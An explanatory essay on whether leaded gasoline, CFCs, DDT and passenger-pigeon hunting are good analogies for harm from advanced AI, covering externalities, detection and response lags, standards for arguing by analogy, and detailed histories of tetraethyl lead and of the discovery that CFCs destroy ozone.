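# Leaded gasoline, CFCs, DDT and the passenger pigeon as analogies for AI risk

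## Externalities, latent harm and argument by analogy

The large-scale use of leaded gasoline, chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and the insecticide DDT, and the commercial hunting of the passenger pigeon, all did damage across a continent or the whole planet. Writers on artificial intelligence cite these uses of technology as precedents. Some argue that advanced AI, meaning systems that match or exceed people at most intellectual work, including ones not yet built, could do comparable or worse damage before anyone stops it. Others conclude that societies notice such damage and correct course in time. The strength of either argument depends on what kind of harm each case involved and whether its causes have a counterpart in AI.

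Oil companies began adding tetraethyl lead (TEL) to gasoline in the 1920s to stop engine knock, the uneven burning of fuel that damages a cylinder. The lead came out of the exhaust, and people breathed and swallowed it. CFCs are stable gases used in refrigerators, spray cans and foams. High in the atmosphere they break down and destroy ozone, which shields living things from ultraviolet light. DDT killed the insects that carry malaria and typhus, but also built up in wild animals and harmed birds of prey. The passenger pigeon was once the most numerous bird in North America. *From Billions to One to None* (Temple, 2022) estimates that 3 to 5 billion were alive in the early 1800s. Hunters supplying city markets killed them in vast numbers, and the last one died in 1914.

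The three chemicals are often grouped together. Vaclav Smil, an emeritus professor at the University of Manitoba, discusses them in *Invention and Innovation* (2023), in a chapter headed "Inventions that turned from welcome to undesirable". The pigeon would not fit there, because the harm came from hunting rather than a pollutant. Railways and the telegraph helped hunters reach the flocks.

### Costs that fall on other people

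An externality is a cost or benefit of an activity that falls on people who did not choose it and that the price does not reflect. CORE Econ's textbook unit *Market successes and failures* illustrates this with a model of an imaginary Caribbean island, where banana growers use a pesticide that washes into the sea and kills fish. Bananas sell for $400 a ton. The first tons cost the growers about $200 each to produce, and the cost of each further ton rises steadily until it reaches $400 at 80,000 tons a year, where the growers stop.

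The 60,000th ton costs $350 to grow, and the growers make $50 on it. In the model, it also costs the fishermen more than $105 in lost catch, so the island as a whole is more than $55 worse off. Every ton beyond 38,000 also leaves the island worse off. On the tons between 38,000 and 80,000, the growers earn about $2.2 million a year and the fishermen lose at least $4.4 million.

Everyone on this island has full information. If one company owned both the plantations and the fishery, it would stop at 38,000 tons with the same knowledge, because it would bear both costs. It would still produce some bananas, because up to 38,000 tons they are worth more than the lost fish. This matters for a product like DDT, which did a great deal of good as well as harm.

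The pigeon hunt also fits the definition of an externality. Each bird a hunter shot left fewer for everyone else, and its market price covered labor and transport but not the loss of future flocks.

The model assumes that money measures everyone's gains and losses equally well, whatever their income. CORE Econ calls this questionable because rich people may be more willing than poor people to give up income for clean air. The assumption seems even more questionable for the loss of a species or damage to the ozone layer.

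### What people knew, and when

Real cases differ from the island in how much people know about the harm. Some harms are unknown to everyone. Some are known to part of the public or some scientists but disputed by other people. Some are obvious to anyone who looks, but the people who cause them do not have to pay for the damage.

CFCs before 1974 are the standard example of unknown harm. The European Environment Agency, in *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001), uses them to illustrate what it calls ignorance. People could not estimate the probability of damage to the ozone layer because the possibility had not occurred to them. The agency distinguishes ignorance from uncertainty, where people can name the harm but not its probability, and from risk, where they know both. CFCs were fairly inert, and less hazardous in the usual ways than the substances they replaced, but they did their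 damage under conditions that no risk appraisal had covered.

Uncertainty encourages disputes, and the European Environment Agency's account of the cattle disease BSE shows one way they go wrong. Veterinary scientists in Britain identified the disease in 1986. The agriculture ministry's early position relied on the belief that cows did not pass it to their calves, but research to check this began only in 1989 and eventually showed that they did. The agency found that officials had meanwhile offered reassurances citing an absence of evidence when no one was looking for any.

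CORE Econ's pesticide model is based on a real case, chlordecone, in which people knew about the harm but left it unpriced. Workers who made chlordecone in the United States reported symptoms of nerve damage, and the US banned it in 1976. Planters in Guadeloupe and Martinique used it from 1972 to 1993. The French government received reports of contamination a few years after the US ban but did not ban chlordecone until 1990, and then exempted the growers for three more years.

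Latent harm is harm already caused or under way that available observation has not yet revealed. The detection lag is the time between the start of a harm and good evidence of it. The response lag is the time between good evidence and effective control of the cause. With chlordecone, the detection lag was short and the response lag was about 17 years, counting from the American ban to the end of the French exemption, so a faster instrument or a better study would have helped very little. With CFCs, by contrast, regulators had no good evidence to act on for decades.

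These lags are partly a matter of judgment, because they depend on when a historian decides there was "good evidence". The European Environment Agency lists several standards of proof, from scientifically based suspicion to proof beyond reasonable doubt. The lower the standard a historian accepts, the shorter the detection lag, the longer the response lag, and the worse the response looks. The agency counted from the first credible warning and found that effective action usually took years or decades, and in some cases more than a century. Part of that time is arguably detection lag rather than response lag.

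It also matters who was ignorant. The agency distinguishes ignorance across a whole society from ignorance within the institution that has to decide, when someone elsewhere already has the relevant information. It found institutional ignorance in most of its case histories. The claim that "nobody knew" often means only that the people in charge had not heard, or had not listened.

Harm can be latent even without a pollutant. Stanton (2014) modeled the passenger pigeon's population over time and applied the criteria of the IUCN Red List, the international register of threatened species. The bird would have qualified as threatened for decades before it died out, if the data and methods had existed. Its rate of decline may have been the only sign that could have revealed the danger in time, because the flocks were still enormous. Hunters could see the killing but had no way to see how fast the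 total population was falling.

Only CFCs fully fit the common description of these cases as harm done before anyone noticed. Physicians objected to leaded gasoline in the 1920s, before most of it had been burned, and biologists raised worries about DDT in the 1940s.

### Three conditions for an unknown planetary threat

Environmental chemists have tried to specify what makes the CFC pattern so dangerous. They started from the planetary boundaries framework, which 28 scientists led by Johan Rockström proposed in 2009. The Stockholm Resilience Centre's *Planetary Boundaries* describes nine processes that regulate the stability of the Earth, each with a safe limit to human pressure. One of the original nine was "chemical pollution", which had no clear definition.

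Persson, Breitholtz and colleagues (2013), in *Confronting Unknown Planetary Boundary Threats from Chemical Pollution*, argued that no single boundary of this kind exists, and that many chemicals could each pose a threat of their own. They set out three conditions that a chemical must meet all at once. MacLeod, Breitholtz and colleagues (2014), in *Identifying chemicals that are Planetary Boundary threats*, built on them, and their version runs roughly as follows:

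1. The chemical has an unknown disruptive effect on a vital Earth system process.
2. Nobody discovers the effect until it is a problem at the global scale.
3. The effect is not readily reversible.

The three conditions are so dangerous together because each one removes a way for regulators to limit the harm. Regulators can restrict a chemical if they know its effect, contain the damage if they find it while it is still local, and rely on a late ban if the damage reverses quickly.

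Whether leaded gasoline, CFCs, DDT and the pigeon hunt pass this test depends partly on its wording. The 2013 version of the second condition also covers effects that "inevitably will be" global by the time of discovery. This helps the case for CFCs, because chemists worked out the threat to ozone in 1974, before anyone had measured the ozone hole. Scheringer, Arp and Cousins (2026), in *Boundaries, Limits, Global Threats*, judge that CFCs meet the conditions. They also state the first condition more broadly, to include harm to human and ecological health. Lead in children's blood could count under this broader wording but not under the narrower one, since a child's nervous system is not an Earth system process. The pigeon's extinction is irreversible, but it happened on one continent and involved no chemical, so it can be compared with the conditions only loosely.

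Applying the test in advance is much harder. *The Global Threat from the Irreversible Accumulation of Trifluoroacetic Acid (TFA)* tries to apply it to a very persistent substance that forms when some newer refrigerants and pesticides break down. The argument on scale and reversibility is strong, because TFA is already in water, soil and plants around the world, so any serious effect would be global by the time it was discovered and very slow to undo. The argument for an unknown effect is weaker, because it rests on measurements above precautionary thresholds and on the possibility that science has missed some effects, which is true of almost any new substance. Other researchers call the risk negligible, pointing to a projected ocean concentration of 0.2 micrograms per liter by 2100, compared with 2,500 at which a species of algae showed no effect. The counterargument is that this comparison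 leaves out life on land and that nobody has tested lifelong exposure.

MacLeod and colleagues concede that the unknown effect is the hardest part. They recommend ranking chemicals by how they spread and persist, while scientists monitor the Earth processes that might be disturbed. The European Environment Agency makes a similar point about CFCs and related compounds. Chemists knew from the start that these substances were new, long-lived and quick to disperse, so they could have worked out that any problem would take many years to go away, even without knowing what it would be.

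However, ignorance alone is not enough to decide what to do. A 2023 version of the planetary boundaries framework set the safe level of insufficiently tested new substances at zero. In *Planetary Boundary for Novel Entities*, Jahnke, Bai and colleagues (2026) reject that limit as unattainable and undesirable because societies depend on many of these substances.

### How an argument by analogy works

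Anyone who applies these cases to AI is arguing by analogy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) sets out the usual form. A source, such as CFCs, resembles a target, such as advanced AI, in certain known respects. The source has some further feature, such as global harm that went unnoticed for decades, and the arguer concludes that the target plausibly has it too. The economist John Maynard Keynes called the known similarities the positive analogy and the known differences the negative analogy. His neutral analogy covers features of the source that may or may not have a counterpart in the target, and there are many of these when the target is an AI system that does not exist yet.

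Counting similarities does not show whether an argument by analogy is good. The philosopher Peter Achinstein pointed out that the relation "has the same color as" among swans has the same logical structure as "is congruent with" among line segments. But the fact that swans of the same color tend to gather in groups is no reason to infer that congruent line segments do too.

A closer resemblance can even weaken an argument by analogy. Microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes, which gives some support to the idea of life on Mars. Mars was warmer 3.5 billion years ago, and so less like Antarctica than it is today, but it was a better candidate for life then because cold makes it harder for things to live.

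An argument by analogy depends on whether the features the two cases share are the ones that produced the outcome. In 1966, the philosopher Mary Hesse required that the shared features be causally related to the feature the arguer wants to transfer, and that the two cases not differ in anything essential to that causal relation. Physicists once modeled heat as a flowing fluid, and on Hesse's view the analogy became unacceptable when they found that heat, unlike a fluid, is not conserved. Paul Bartha's 2010 account is more flexible. He asks for a clear, though not necessarily causal, connection between the shared features and the outcome in the source case, and for some reason to think the same connection could hold in the target case.

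The flexibility has some merit. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with electricity in the laboratory and guessed that pointed metal rods would attract lightning, as they did electricity. He knew of no mechanism linking those properties to the attraction. But Franklin was proposing an experiment, and nobody can safely run the equivalent experiment on a planetary harm. An argument about AI therefore depends more on the analogy itself, which is a reason to hold the analogy to something close to Hesse's standard.

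The strength of the CFC analogy depends on which explanation of the damage it uses. One explanation is that the molecules were stable enough to survive until they reached the stratosphere, and software has no obvious counterpart to that. Another is that people tested CFCs for the dangers they already had in mind, and the real danger appeared under conditions they had not considered. That could plausibly happen with an AI system, so the second explanation makes a much better analogy. The same requirement applies to hopeful arguments. If governments controlled CFCs because of some feature of the chemical industry, the success transfers to AI only if AI development shares that feature.

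Writers also differ, often without saying so, in how strong a conclusion they want to draw. An analogy can raise the probability of a claim or merely show that the claim deserves investigation. According to the encyclopedia, these uses are distinct, and it is hard to translate one into the other. One good case may be enough to justify looking for latent harm from AI, but it is not enough to estimate how likely that harm is.

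Textbooks advise that several analogies are stronger than one if they support the same conclusion, which is presumably why these cases so often appear together. Leaded gasoline, however, is evidence of how companies and officials respond to a warning, while CFCs are evidence of what happens when there is no warning. Only CFCs therefore support the claim that AI could do harm before anyone notices, and citing leaded gasoline as well does not strengthen it.

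## Warnings heard and set aside: leaded gasoline

Experts predicted the harm from leaded gasoline using existing knowledge, but the people who could have prevented it gave the prediction little weight. Scientists wrote to General Motors (GM) and the US government about lead in gasoline before the first gallon went on sale in February 1923. By contrast, nobody had warned about the ozone layer when CFCs came into use.

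Those who warned against leaded gasoline had a long medical record to draw on. Needleman and Gee's *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'* takes the quotation in its title from Dioscorides, a physician in Nero's army. In 1768 George Baker traced an epidemic of colic in Devon to lead fittings in the cider mills. In 1892 an Australian doctor reported that children were poisoning themselves by chewing lead paint. Alice Hamilton, a physician who became the first woman on the Harvard faculty, found more than 500 cases of lead poisoning among workers in Illinois.

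Most of these people had swallowed or inhaled a lot of lead. In the 1920s it was still unclear whether much smaller amounts, breathed by everyone for years, would also do harm. The companies relied on that gap in the evidence to defend their product.

### Engine knock and the choice of lead

A gasoline engine gets more power from its fuel if the piston compresses the mixture of fuel and air more tightly before the spark. With the gasoline of the 1910s, tight compression made some of the mixture ignite at the wrong moment, which caused a knocking noise, wasted power and damaged the engine. In 1916, Charles Kettering, who later became GM's head of research, assigned a young engineer named Thomas Midgley to the problem.

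The early work relied heavily on luck. Kovarik (1994) recounts in *Charles F. Kettering and the 1921 discovery of tetraethyl lead* that Kettering guessed a red fuel would absorb more heat. His staff had no red dye that day, so they tried iodine, and the knocking eased. When they later found some red dye, it had no effect on the knocking.

To stop engine knock, Midgley's team worked on mixing gasoline with a large share of another fuel, such as ethanol or benzene, and on adding a few grams of some chemical to each gallon. On December 9, 1921, they found that two to four grams of TEL per gallon stopped the knock, at a cost of about a penny. *ETHYL* (Kovarik, 2005) cites a 1923 letter in which Midgley calculated that GM could capture a fifth of the gasoline market and make about $36 million a year.

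Midgley knew that ethanol also worked. In October 1921 he drove to an engineers' meeting in a car running on a blend with 30 percent alcohol, and praised the fuel there. In April 1925 he told the American Chemical Society that TEL was the only available material that could prevent engine knock. Kovarik shows convincingly that this was false. Standard Oil, GM's partner in the lead business, was selling a benzene blend around Baltimore and Washington, and a Commerce Department report from the same spring found that about two dozen other countries routinely used alcohol blends.

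It is less clear that ethanol could have replaced lead across the whole American market at a price drivers would accept. In 1921 Midgley put the cost of alcohol from farm waste at two dollars a gallon, while the Ford Motor Company, a competitor of GM, reported a cost of 10 to 20 cents in 1925. Midgley estimated that benzene from coal would meet only about a fifth of demand, and scientists later found that it causes cancer. US Navy tests in 1933 found that a blend with 20 percent alcohol was almost exactly equivalent to leaded gasoline in performance. Lead was probably the cheapest of the remedies available.

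### The deaths at Bayway

In 1922 the chemist Mansfield Clark warned the US Public Health Service that lead dust would hang over busy streets. The Surgeon General, Hugh Cumming, asked GM's chairman whether the company had considered the effect on public health. Midgley answered that GM took the question seriously but had collected no experimental data. He nevertheless predicted that the average street would have too little lead to detect. Within months he was ill with lead poisoning himself, according to Wunsch's (2026) review of Daniel Stone's *American Poison*.

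GM and Standard Oil of New Jersey set up the Ethyl Corporation in 1924 to sell the additive, and kept the word "lead" out of its name and advertising. That autumn Standard Oil began making TEL at its Bayway refinery in New Jersey, where workers breathed the concentrated vapor. In late October men there began to hallucinate and became violent. Five died within days, and about 35 others fell seriously ill. (Kovarik gives the death toll as five in one place and seven in another.)

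Workers had already died at GM's laboratory in Dayton and at a DuPont plant in Deepwater, New Jersey. *New York Times* reporters eventually uncovered more than 300 poisonings at Deepwater. Workers there called the plant "the house of butterflies" because the victims hallucinated insects. Midgley told the press that the Bayway men had been careless, and he poured TEL over his hands to show that it was safe.

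New York City, Philadelphia and New Jersey banned sales of leaded gasoline. The companies replied that motorists used a very dilute product, so factory deaths were no guide to the risk in the street. This point was reasonable, because the deaths showed only what concentrated TEL could do. But the companies also claimed that the dilute product was safe, and their evidence was poor. It came mainly from a study in which the US Bureau of Mines exposed animals to exhaust. GM paid for the work, and Ethyl had the right to approve drafts of the report. Hamilton objected that the researchers had kept the cages well ventilated and had not let lead dust build up.

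### The conference of 1925 and its short study

On May 20, 1925, Cumming brought more than 100 people from industry and public health to Washington. They met for less than seven hours and argued for much of that time about who bore the burden of proof. Touart, a doctor who had treated many of the poisoned workers, wanted leaded gasoline kept off the market until someone conclusively showed that it was not poisonous. Hamilton pointed out that a company can control conditions in a factory but not in a whole country. That spring, Yandell Henderson, a Yale physiologist, predicted that the poisoning would develop very gradually and that nearly everyone would be using leaded gasoline before the government noticed.

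Frank Howard of Ethyl called TEL an "apparent gift of God" that would save fuel, and asked whether the country should give it up because some animals had died in some experiments. Emery Hayhurst, an Ohio health official who was also a paid consultant to Ethyl, argued that 27 months of public sales would have turned up some poisonings if the product were dangerous. His argument would work for a poison that acts quickly and has obvious symptoms, but it could not rule out the slow poisoning Henderson had described.

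Ethyl suspended sales while a committee of medical experts investigated. Over seven months, the committee studied 252 drivers, garage workers and factory workers. Some had damaged red blood cells, but none had obvious outward signs of lead poisoning.

The committee relied on a test from Ethyl's laboratory to estimate how much lead the general public would breathe. In that test, 70 percent of the lead was missing from the exhaust, and Ethyl's chemist concluded that it must have stayed in the engine. On that basis Reed Hunt of Harvard made a "very tentative" estimate of 0.02 micrograms of lead per cubic meter of air. In 1977 the air in Philadelphia contained 1.3 to 1.6 micrograms, at least 65 times as much. Growth in traffic accounts for some of the difference, but the estimate also relied on engines retaining most of the lead that passes through them, which they cannot do indefinitely.

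The committee reported in January 1926 that there were then "no good grounds" for a ban. It also warned that wider use and longer exposure might eventually cause chronic disease, and urged the government to keep investigating. This seems a defensible reading of seven months of data. The larger failure was that the Public Health Service never did that research. Ethyl agreed to a voluntary limit on TEL per gallon, and by the mid-1930s at least 70 percent of American gasoline contained TEL.

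### Kehoe's rule

The companies had meanwhile found their own authority on lead in Robert Kehoe, Ethyl's medical director. He also ran a University of Cincinnati laboratory that Ethyl, DuPont and GM had founded with a gift of $130,000. For the next 40 years, he defended the rule that a product should stay in use until someone shows that it does harm, which was the reverse of what Touart had asked for.

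Nobody can conclusively prove that a product is harmless, so Touart's rule, applied strictly, would keep many useful things off the market. Hayhurst made roughly this argument in a private letter, agreeing that lead was undesirable but fearing for "human progress" under such restrictions. Kehoe's rule did so much damage because it required evidence of harm, while nearly all of the research was paid for by the lead and gasoline companies, which stood to lose from such evidence.

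Kehoe ran experiments in which volunteers ate or breathed measured amounts of lead for months and sometimes years. From these he derived thresholds of 80 micrograms per deciliter of blood for adults and 60 for children, below which he considered lead harmless. He also held that lead in the body was natural. He had first compared men who handled TEL with other men at the same plant, and found lead in both groups. Critics said the second group had also breathed the fumes. Kehoe accepted this and went to a remote farming village in Mexico, where he again found lead in everyone. He concluded that people had always carried lead and that it could do them little harm.

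### Why small doses escaped notice

At low doses, lead causes no symptom a doctor would recognize. A child who has lost five IQ points looks like any other child, and nobody knows what the child would have scored without the lead. The loss is visible only in a large group, in the average and at the extremes. On the usual IQ scale, with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, about 2.3 percent of people score below 70 (severely impaired) and the same share score above 130 (exceptionally gifted). If everyone loses five points, the share below 70 roughly doubles to 4.8 percent, and the share above 130 more than halves to about 1 percent.

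To detect such a shift, researchers need to compare people who have taken in a lot of lead with those who have taken in very little. By the 1950s almost everyone in an industrial country was breathing it. Blood tests were also a poor guide to past exposure. In *Environmental lead risk in the 21st century*, Chen, Gazze and colleagues (2025) estimate that lead circulates in the blood for about 38 days before it goes into the bones.

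Clair Patterson, a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology, came to the problem while working out the age of the Earth from the lead that uranium leaves behind as it decays. Lead from the air, the water and his own hair kept contaminating his samples, so he developed extremely clean methods to keep it out. When he used them on ocean water, ancient remains and dated layers of Greenland ice, he found that earlier scientists had mistaken modern contamination for the natural level of lead.

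In 1965 Patterson published a paper concluding that the atmosphere of the northern hemisphere held about 1,000 times its natural amount of lead. Kehoe, who reviewed it for the journal, called Patterson "woefully ignorant" and recommended publication so that others could demolish the argument. More recent work supports Patterson. Chen and colleagues cite an estimate that preindustrial people had 0.016 micrograms of lead per deciliter of blood. The average American child in 1976 had 13.7, more than 800 times as much.

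Kehoe's Mexican farmers had therefore never been a valid comparison group, because they carried lead levels typical of the 20th century, which Kehoe had mistaken for natural ones. But Patterson's measurements did not show that the lead was hurting anyone. An unnatural level can still be harmless, so his claim that many people were suffering from chronic lead poisoning went beyond what he had measured, and researchers still had to look for the damage in people.

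### Needleman's study of children's teeth

Herbert Needleman, a pediatrician and psychiatrist, measured children's past exposure to lead by collecting their shed baby teeth, which store lead as bone does. He and his colleagues recruited first and second graders in Chelsea and Somerville, Massachusetts, between 1975 and 1978 and analyzed the teeth of 2,146 children. *Deficits in psychologic and classroom performance of children with elevated dentine lead* (Needleman, Gunnoe and colleagues, 1979) compared 58 children with high lead levels to 100 with low levels. The high group had at least 27 parts per million and the low group less than 5.1, according to The Pump Handle, a public health blog. None of the children had been diagnosed with lead poisoning.

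The high-lead group scored significantly lower on a standard IQ test, by a little over four points on average, and did worse on tests of attention and speech processing. The researchers checked 39 other variables and found that none explained the differences. Comparing the two extremes made a difference easier to detect, but could not show how the harm changed with the dose. However, teachers had filled out questionnaires on all 2,146 children, and these showed that problem behavior in class rose step by step with the lead in the teeth.

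The study had critics, some with ties to the lead industry. The psychologist Claire Ernhart argued from 1981 that Needleman had not controlled properly for other influences on IQ. She and another psychologist, Sandra Scarr, also charged that he had selected cases in a biased way and had run so many tests that some were bound to come out positive by chance. Needleman gives his side in *Salem Comes to the National Institutes of Health* (1992). A committee advising the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) reviewed the charges in the 1980s, and reanalyses of the data, including one by the EPA's policy office, confirmed the link between lead and IQ.

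The psychologists Ernhart and Scarr examined Needleman's printouts in 1990, when both were defense witnesses in a lawsuit over lead pollution. Geneson, a lawyer whose firm had represented Ethyl and DuPont, then sent their complaint to the National Institutes of Health. *On Being a Whistleblower* (Ernhart, Scarr and Geneson, 1993) presents the complaint as part of a scientist's duty to report possible misconduct.

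A University of Pittsburgh hearing board unanimously cleared Needleman of misconduct in May 1992, and the federal Office of Research Integrity did the same in 1994. But Sklaroff (1994) reported in *Health Column* that the federal investigators found he had misrepresented details of his methods and published graphs that misplotted the results, and that they told him to send corrections to the journals. They did not find that the errors had changed his conclusions, according to his obituary in the Valley News.

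By then more than a dozen other groups had found similar effects, so the conclusion no longer depended on the 1979 study. Needleman and Gee describe a later pooled analysis of seven groups of children, which linked a rise in blood lead from below 1 to 10 micrograms per deciliter with a loss of about six IQ points, and a further rise from 10 to 20 with a considerably smaller loss. If this is right, the first small doses do the most harm per microgram, and there is no sign of the safe threshold that Kehoe had placed at 60 for children.

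### The catalytic converter and the end of leaded gasoline

The US government began to remove lead from gasoline several years before Needleman's study appeared, partly to protect catalytic converters. The Clean Air Act of 1970 required carmakers to cut emissions of carbon monoxide, unburned fuel and nitrogen oxides by 90 percent. GM's solution was the catalytic converter, which breaks down these pollutants on platinum surfaces in the exhaust system. Lead coats the platinum and ruins it, so new cars needed unleaded gasoline, and filling stations across the country sold it from the mid-1970s.

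The catalytic converter overcame much of lead's entrenchment, the growing dependence that makes a technology hard to withdraw. GM, which had sold its share of Ethyl in 1962, now needed lead out of the fuel. Wunsch even credits the converter, rather than the health campaign, with ending leaded gasoline.

Old cars could go on burning leaded gasoline for as long as they ran, and leaded fuel still made up 40 percent of sales in 1985. The EPA limited the lead in gasoline through a health rule, which it proposed in 1972 and issued in 1973. An official named Hanson, who wrote the proposal, had trouble finding scientists who would support it in public, according to *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation to Remove Lead*. The average gallon then held 2.2 grams of lead. The EPA tightened the limit several times, and it reached 0.1 grams per gallon in January 1986.

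Ethyl and DuPont sued to block the health rule, arguing that lead in the air had poisoned nobody. They won at first, but in 1976 the full appeals court ruled that the Clean Air Act was precautionary and that regulation "should precede, and hopefully prevent, the perceived harm". The decision applied a form of the precautionary principle, the view that plausible serious harm can justify action before it is proved. The court set aside Kehoe's rule three years before Needleman published the kind of evidence the rule required.

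The United States banned leaded fuel for road vehicles in 1996, about 70 years after Henderson's warning but only 17 years after Needleman's study.

Europe also acted for a mixture of reasons. British campaigners wanted lead out of gasoline to protect children's health, while Germany wanted catalytic converters because air pollution was killing its forests. The two causes came together in 1983, and a 1985 European directive required every member state to offer unleaded gasoline by 1989. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded gasoline for cars, stopped in 2021. Small piston-engine aircraft still burn it, and lead from past use remains in the soil.

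Lead levels in Americans' blood fell as lead came out of gasoline. Between 1976 and 1980, the amount of lead used in American gasoline dropped by half, and average blood lead dropped by 37 percent. The share of American children aged one to five with at least 10 micrograms of lead per deciliter of blood fell from 77.8 percent in the late 1970s to 4.4 percent by the early 1990s.

Some of this improvement came from the United States banning lead in household paint and manufacturers ending the use of lead solder in food cans. International evidence helps separate the causes. *Relation of blood lead levels and lead in gasoline* (Angrand, Collins and colleagues, 2022) added 38 studies to an earlier review of 17 and found that blood lead fell after the removal of leaded gasoline in every country examined. Declines in blood lead and gasoline lead generally matched closely in timing, but there were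 exceptions. In Christchurch, New Zealand, blood lead fell between 1978 and 1984 while the lead in gasoline stayed the same. In Mumbai, the lead in each liter halved but gasoline use doubled, and blood lead hardly changed, as one would expect if gasoline was the main source of lead there.

### Lost IQ, deaths and crime

Chen and colleagues calculate that leaded gasoline put more than nine million metric tons of lead into the environment. They conclude that in the 1970s and 1980s at least half of the world's people had blood lead levels that would trigger action today. Needleman and Gee report that average IQ in the United States rose by an estimated five to six points as blood lead fell. The reduction of lead in gasoline probably accounts for most of that gain, but reductions in paint and solder account for some of it.

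Estimates of deaths are harder to connect to gasoline. Lead raises blood pressure and damages the heart and kidneys, and the Global Burden of Disease study for 2019 attributed about 0.9 million deaths a year to it. *Global burden of cardiovascular disease attributable to lead exposure*, which uses the study's 2021 edition, describes the latest estimates as substantially higher. Chen and colleagues also put the economic loss from childhood exposure at more than $3.4 trillion a year.

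These totals cover lead from every source, and most of them concern ongoing exposure. About 85 percent of the lead produced today goes into batteries, which unlicensed workshops in poorer countries often recycle with few precautions. Coal smoke, lead paint, glazed pottery and adulterated spices add more. Leaded exhaust that people breathed decades ago presumably still contributes to some deaths from heart disease, since bones store lead and can release it in old age. But it would be a mistake to attribute all 0.9 million deaths a year to leaded gasoline.

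The link to crime is much more contested. The economist Rick Nevin plotted American sales of leaded gasoline against violent crime and found curves of roughly the same shape, with crime trailing lead by about 20 years. The delay makes sense if lead harms small children who later reach the age when people commit most crimes. Needleman also found more antisocial behavior among adolescents with more lead in their bodies, and teachers in his 1979 study described high-lead children as more impulsive.

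Still, many things rose and fell in the United States over those decades, and a researcher who can choose the delay can often make two such curves line up. Lead may well have contributed to crime, but the matching curves are weak evidence of how much. The evidence on IQ is far stronger because it comes from studies that measured lead and test scores in the same children.

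## Harm nobody could see at the start: CFCs and the ozone layer

Thomas Midgley, who had found the lead additive for GM, also led the team that developed CFCs. CFCs passed every safety test anyone thought to run, and for more than 40 years nobody suggested they could damage the ozone layer.

### A safe refrigerant

A refrigerator cools food by letting a liquid evaporate inside it and then compressing the vapor back into a liquid outside. The liquid has to boil at a low temperature, and those used in the 1920s were dangerous. Ammonia and sulfur dioxide are toxic, propane is flammable, and methyl chloride is both. Methyl chloride also has little smell, and leaks from refrigerators killed several people in Chicago at the end of the decade.

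In 1928 Charles Kettering asked Midgley to find a safer refrigerant for Frigidaire, GM's refrigerator business. Midgley and two chemists, Albert Henne and Robert McNary, settled on compounds of carbon, chlorine and fluorine. They made a little dichlorodifluoromethane, now called CFC-12, and had a guinea pig breathe it. The first batch did the animal no harm, but the second killed it. Four of their five bottles of one ingredient were impure and produced phosgene, a poison gas, which the chemists learned to remove. Midgley later thought they would have given up if they had opened one of the bad bottles first.

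In 1930 Thomas Midgley showed CFC-12 to the American Chemical Society by filling his lungs with it and blowing out a candle. This demonstration was honest, unlike his one with tetraethyl lead, because CFC-12 does not burn and people can breathe a fair amount of it without harm. GM and DuPont set up a company to sell it. After the Second World War, manufacturers also used CFCs in spray cans, foams, air conditioners and solvents for cleaning electronics.

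CFCs are safe in a kitchen because they hardly react with anything, and for the same reason they stay in the air. In the lower atmosphere, most gases that people release dissolve in rain, break apart in sunlight, or react with hydroxyl, a short-lived molecule that pulls hydrogen atoms off other molecules. CFCs barely dissolve in water, do not absorb the sunlight that reaches the ground, and contain no hydrogen. They are therefore a stock pollutant, one that leaves the environment more slowly than it enters. They drift for decades, and air currents gradually carry them into the stratosphere, where the ozone layer is.

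### Lovelock, Rowland and Molina

CFC concentrations in ordinary air were too low to measure until James Lovelock, an independent British scientist, invented the electron capture detector in 1957. In 1971 and 1972 he used it aboard the research ship *Shackleton* on a voyage to Antarctica and found CFC-11, a common spray-can gas, even in the middle of the Atlantic. The average was around 50 parts per trillion, roughly the amount expected if nearly all the CFC-11 ever released were still in the air.

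Lovelock thought the gas would be useful for tracing winds. In 1973 he and his colleagues wrote that its presence posed "no conceivable hazard". This was true of the hazards known at the time, since 50 parts per trillion is too little to poison anyone.

Sherwood Rowland, a chemist at the University of California, Irvine, heard about the measurements and wondered what eventually happened to the gas. In late 1973 he and Mario Molina, who had just joined his group, looked for anything in the lower atmosphere that would remove it and found nothing important. Higher up, the gas would meet ultraviolet light strong enough to break it apart. For CFC-12 the reaction is:

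CCl₂F₂ + ultraviolet light → CClF₂ + Cl

The amount of chlorine was tiny compared with the amount of ozone, so the problem might have ended there. But Molina and Rowland realized that a single chlorine atom could destroy ozone (O₃) over and over again:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

In the first reaction, the chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from ozone, leaving ordinary oxygen and forming chlorine monoxide. In the second, the chlorine monoxide reacts with a free oxygen atom, which sunlight constantly produces in the upper stratosphere. Together, the reactions turn O₃ and O into two molecules of O₂ and release the chlorine atom, which can destroy tens of thousands of ozone molecules by repeating the cycle.

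The cycle stops when the chlorine forms a less reactive compound. A chlorine atom can react with methane to form hydrogen chloride (HCl), or chlorine monoxide can combine with nitrogen dioxide to form chlorine nitrate (ClONO₂). Chemists call these compounds reservoirs because they hold chlorine that can later become active again. At any moment, most of the chlorine in the stratosphere is in reservoirs.

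Molina and Rowland published their argument in *Nature* in June 1974. They soon estimated that if CFC production stayed constant, the world would eventually lose 7 to 13 percent of its ozone. More ultraviolet light would then reach the ground and cause more skin cancer, eye damage and harm to crops.

Parts of the argument were much older. The European Environment Agency's history of the case mentions laboratory experiments from 1907 and 1934 in which chlorine made ozone break down in light. In 1970 Paul Crutzen described a similar cycle involving nitrogen oxides, and other researchers were already studying chlorine from rocket exhaust. But nobody had connected this chemistry to the gas in refrigerators and spray cans. Someone could perhaps have made the connection several years earlier, but it is hard to see how Midgley could have made it in 1930.

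### The industry's response and the spray-can ban

DuPont, the largest producer, made about a quarter of the world's CFCs. DuPont and other companies argued that the theory depended on computer models and that nobody had measured any loss of ozone. In 1975 DuPont ran newspaper advertisements promising to stop production if reputable evidence showed that the effect of CFCs on ozone was a health hazard.

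This position resembles Kehoe's rule, but it was more reasonable for CFCs in 1975 than for lead in 1925, because the CFC hazard was a new hypothesis, while lead had been known to be poisonous since ancient times. Its weakness was that CFCs already in the air would go on destroying ozone for decades, so by the time anyone could measure the loss, much more would be unavoidable.

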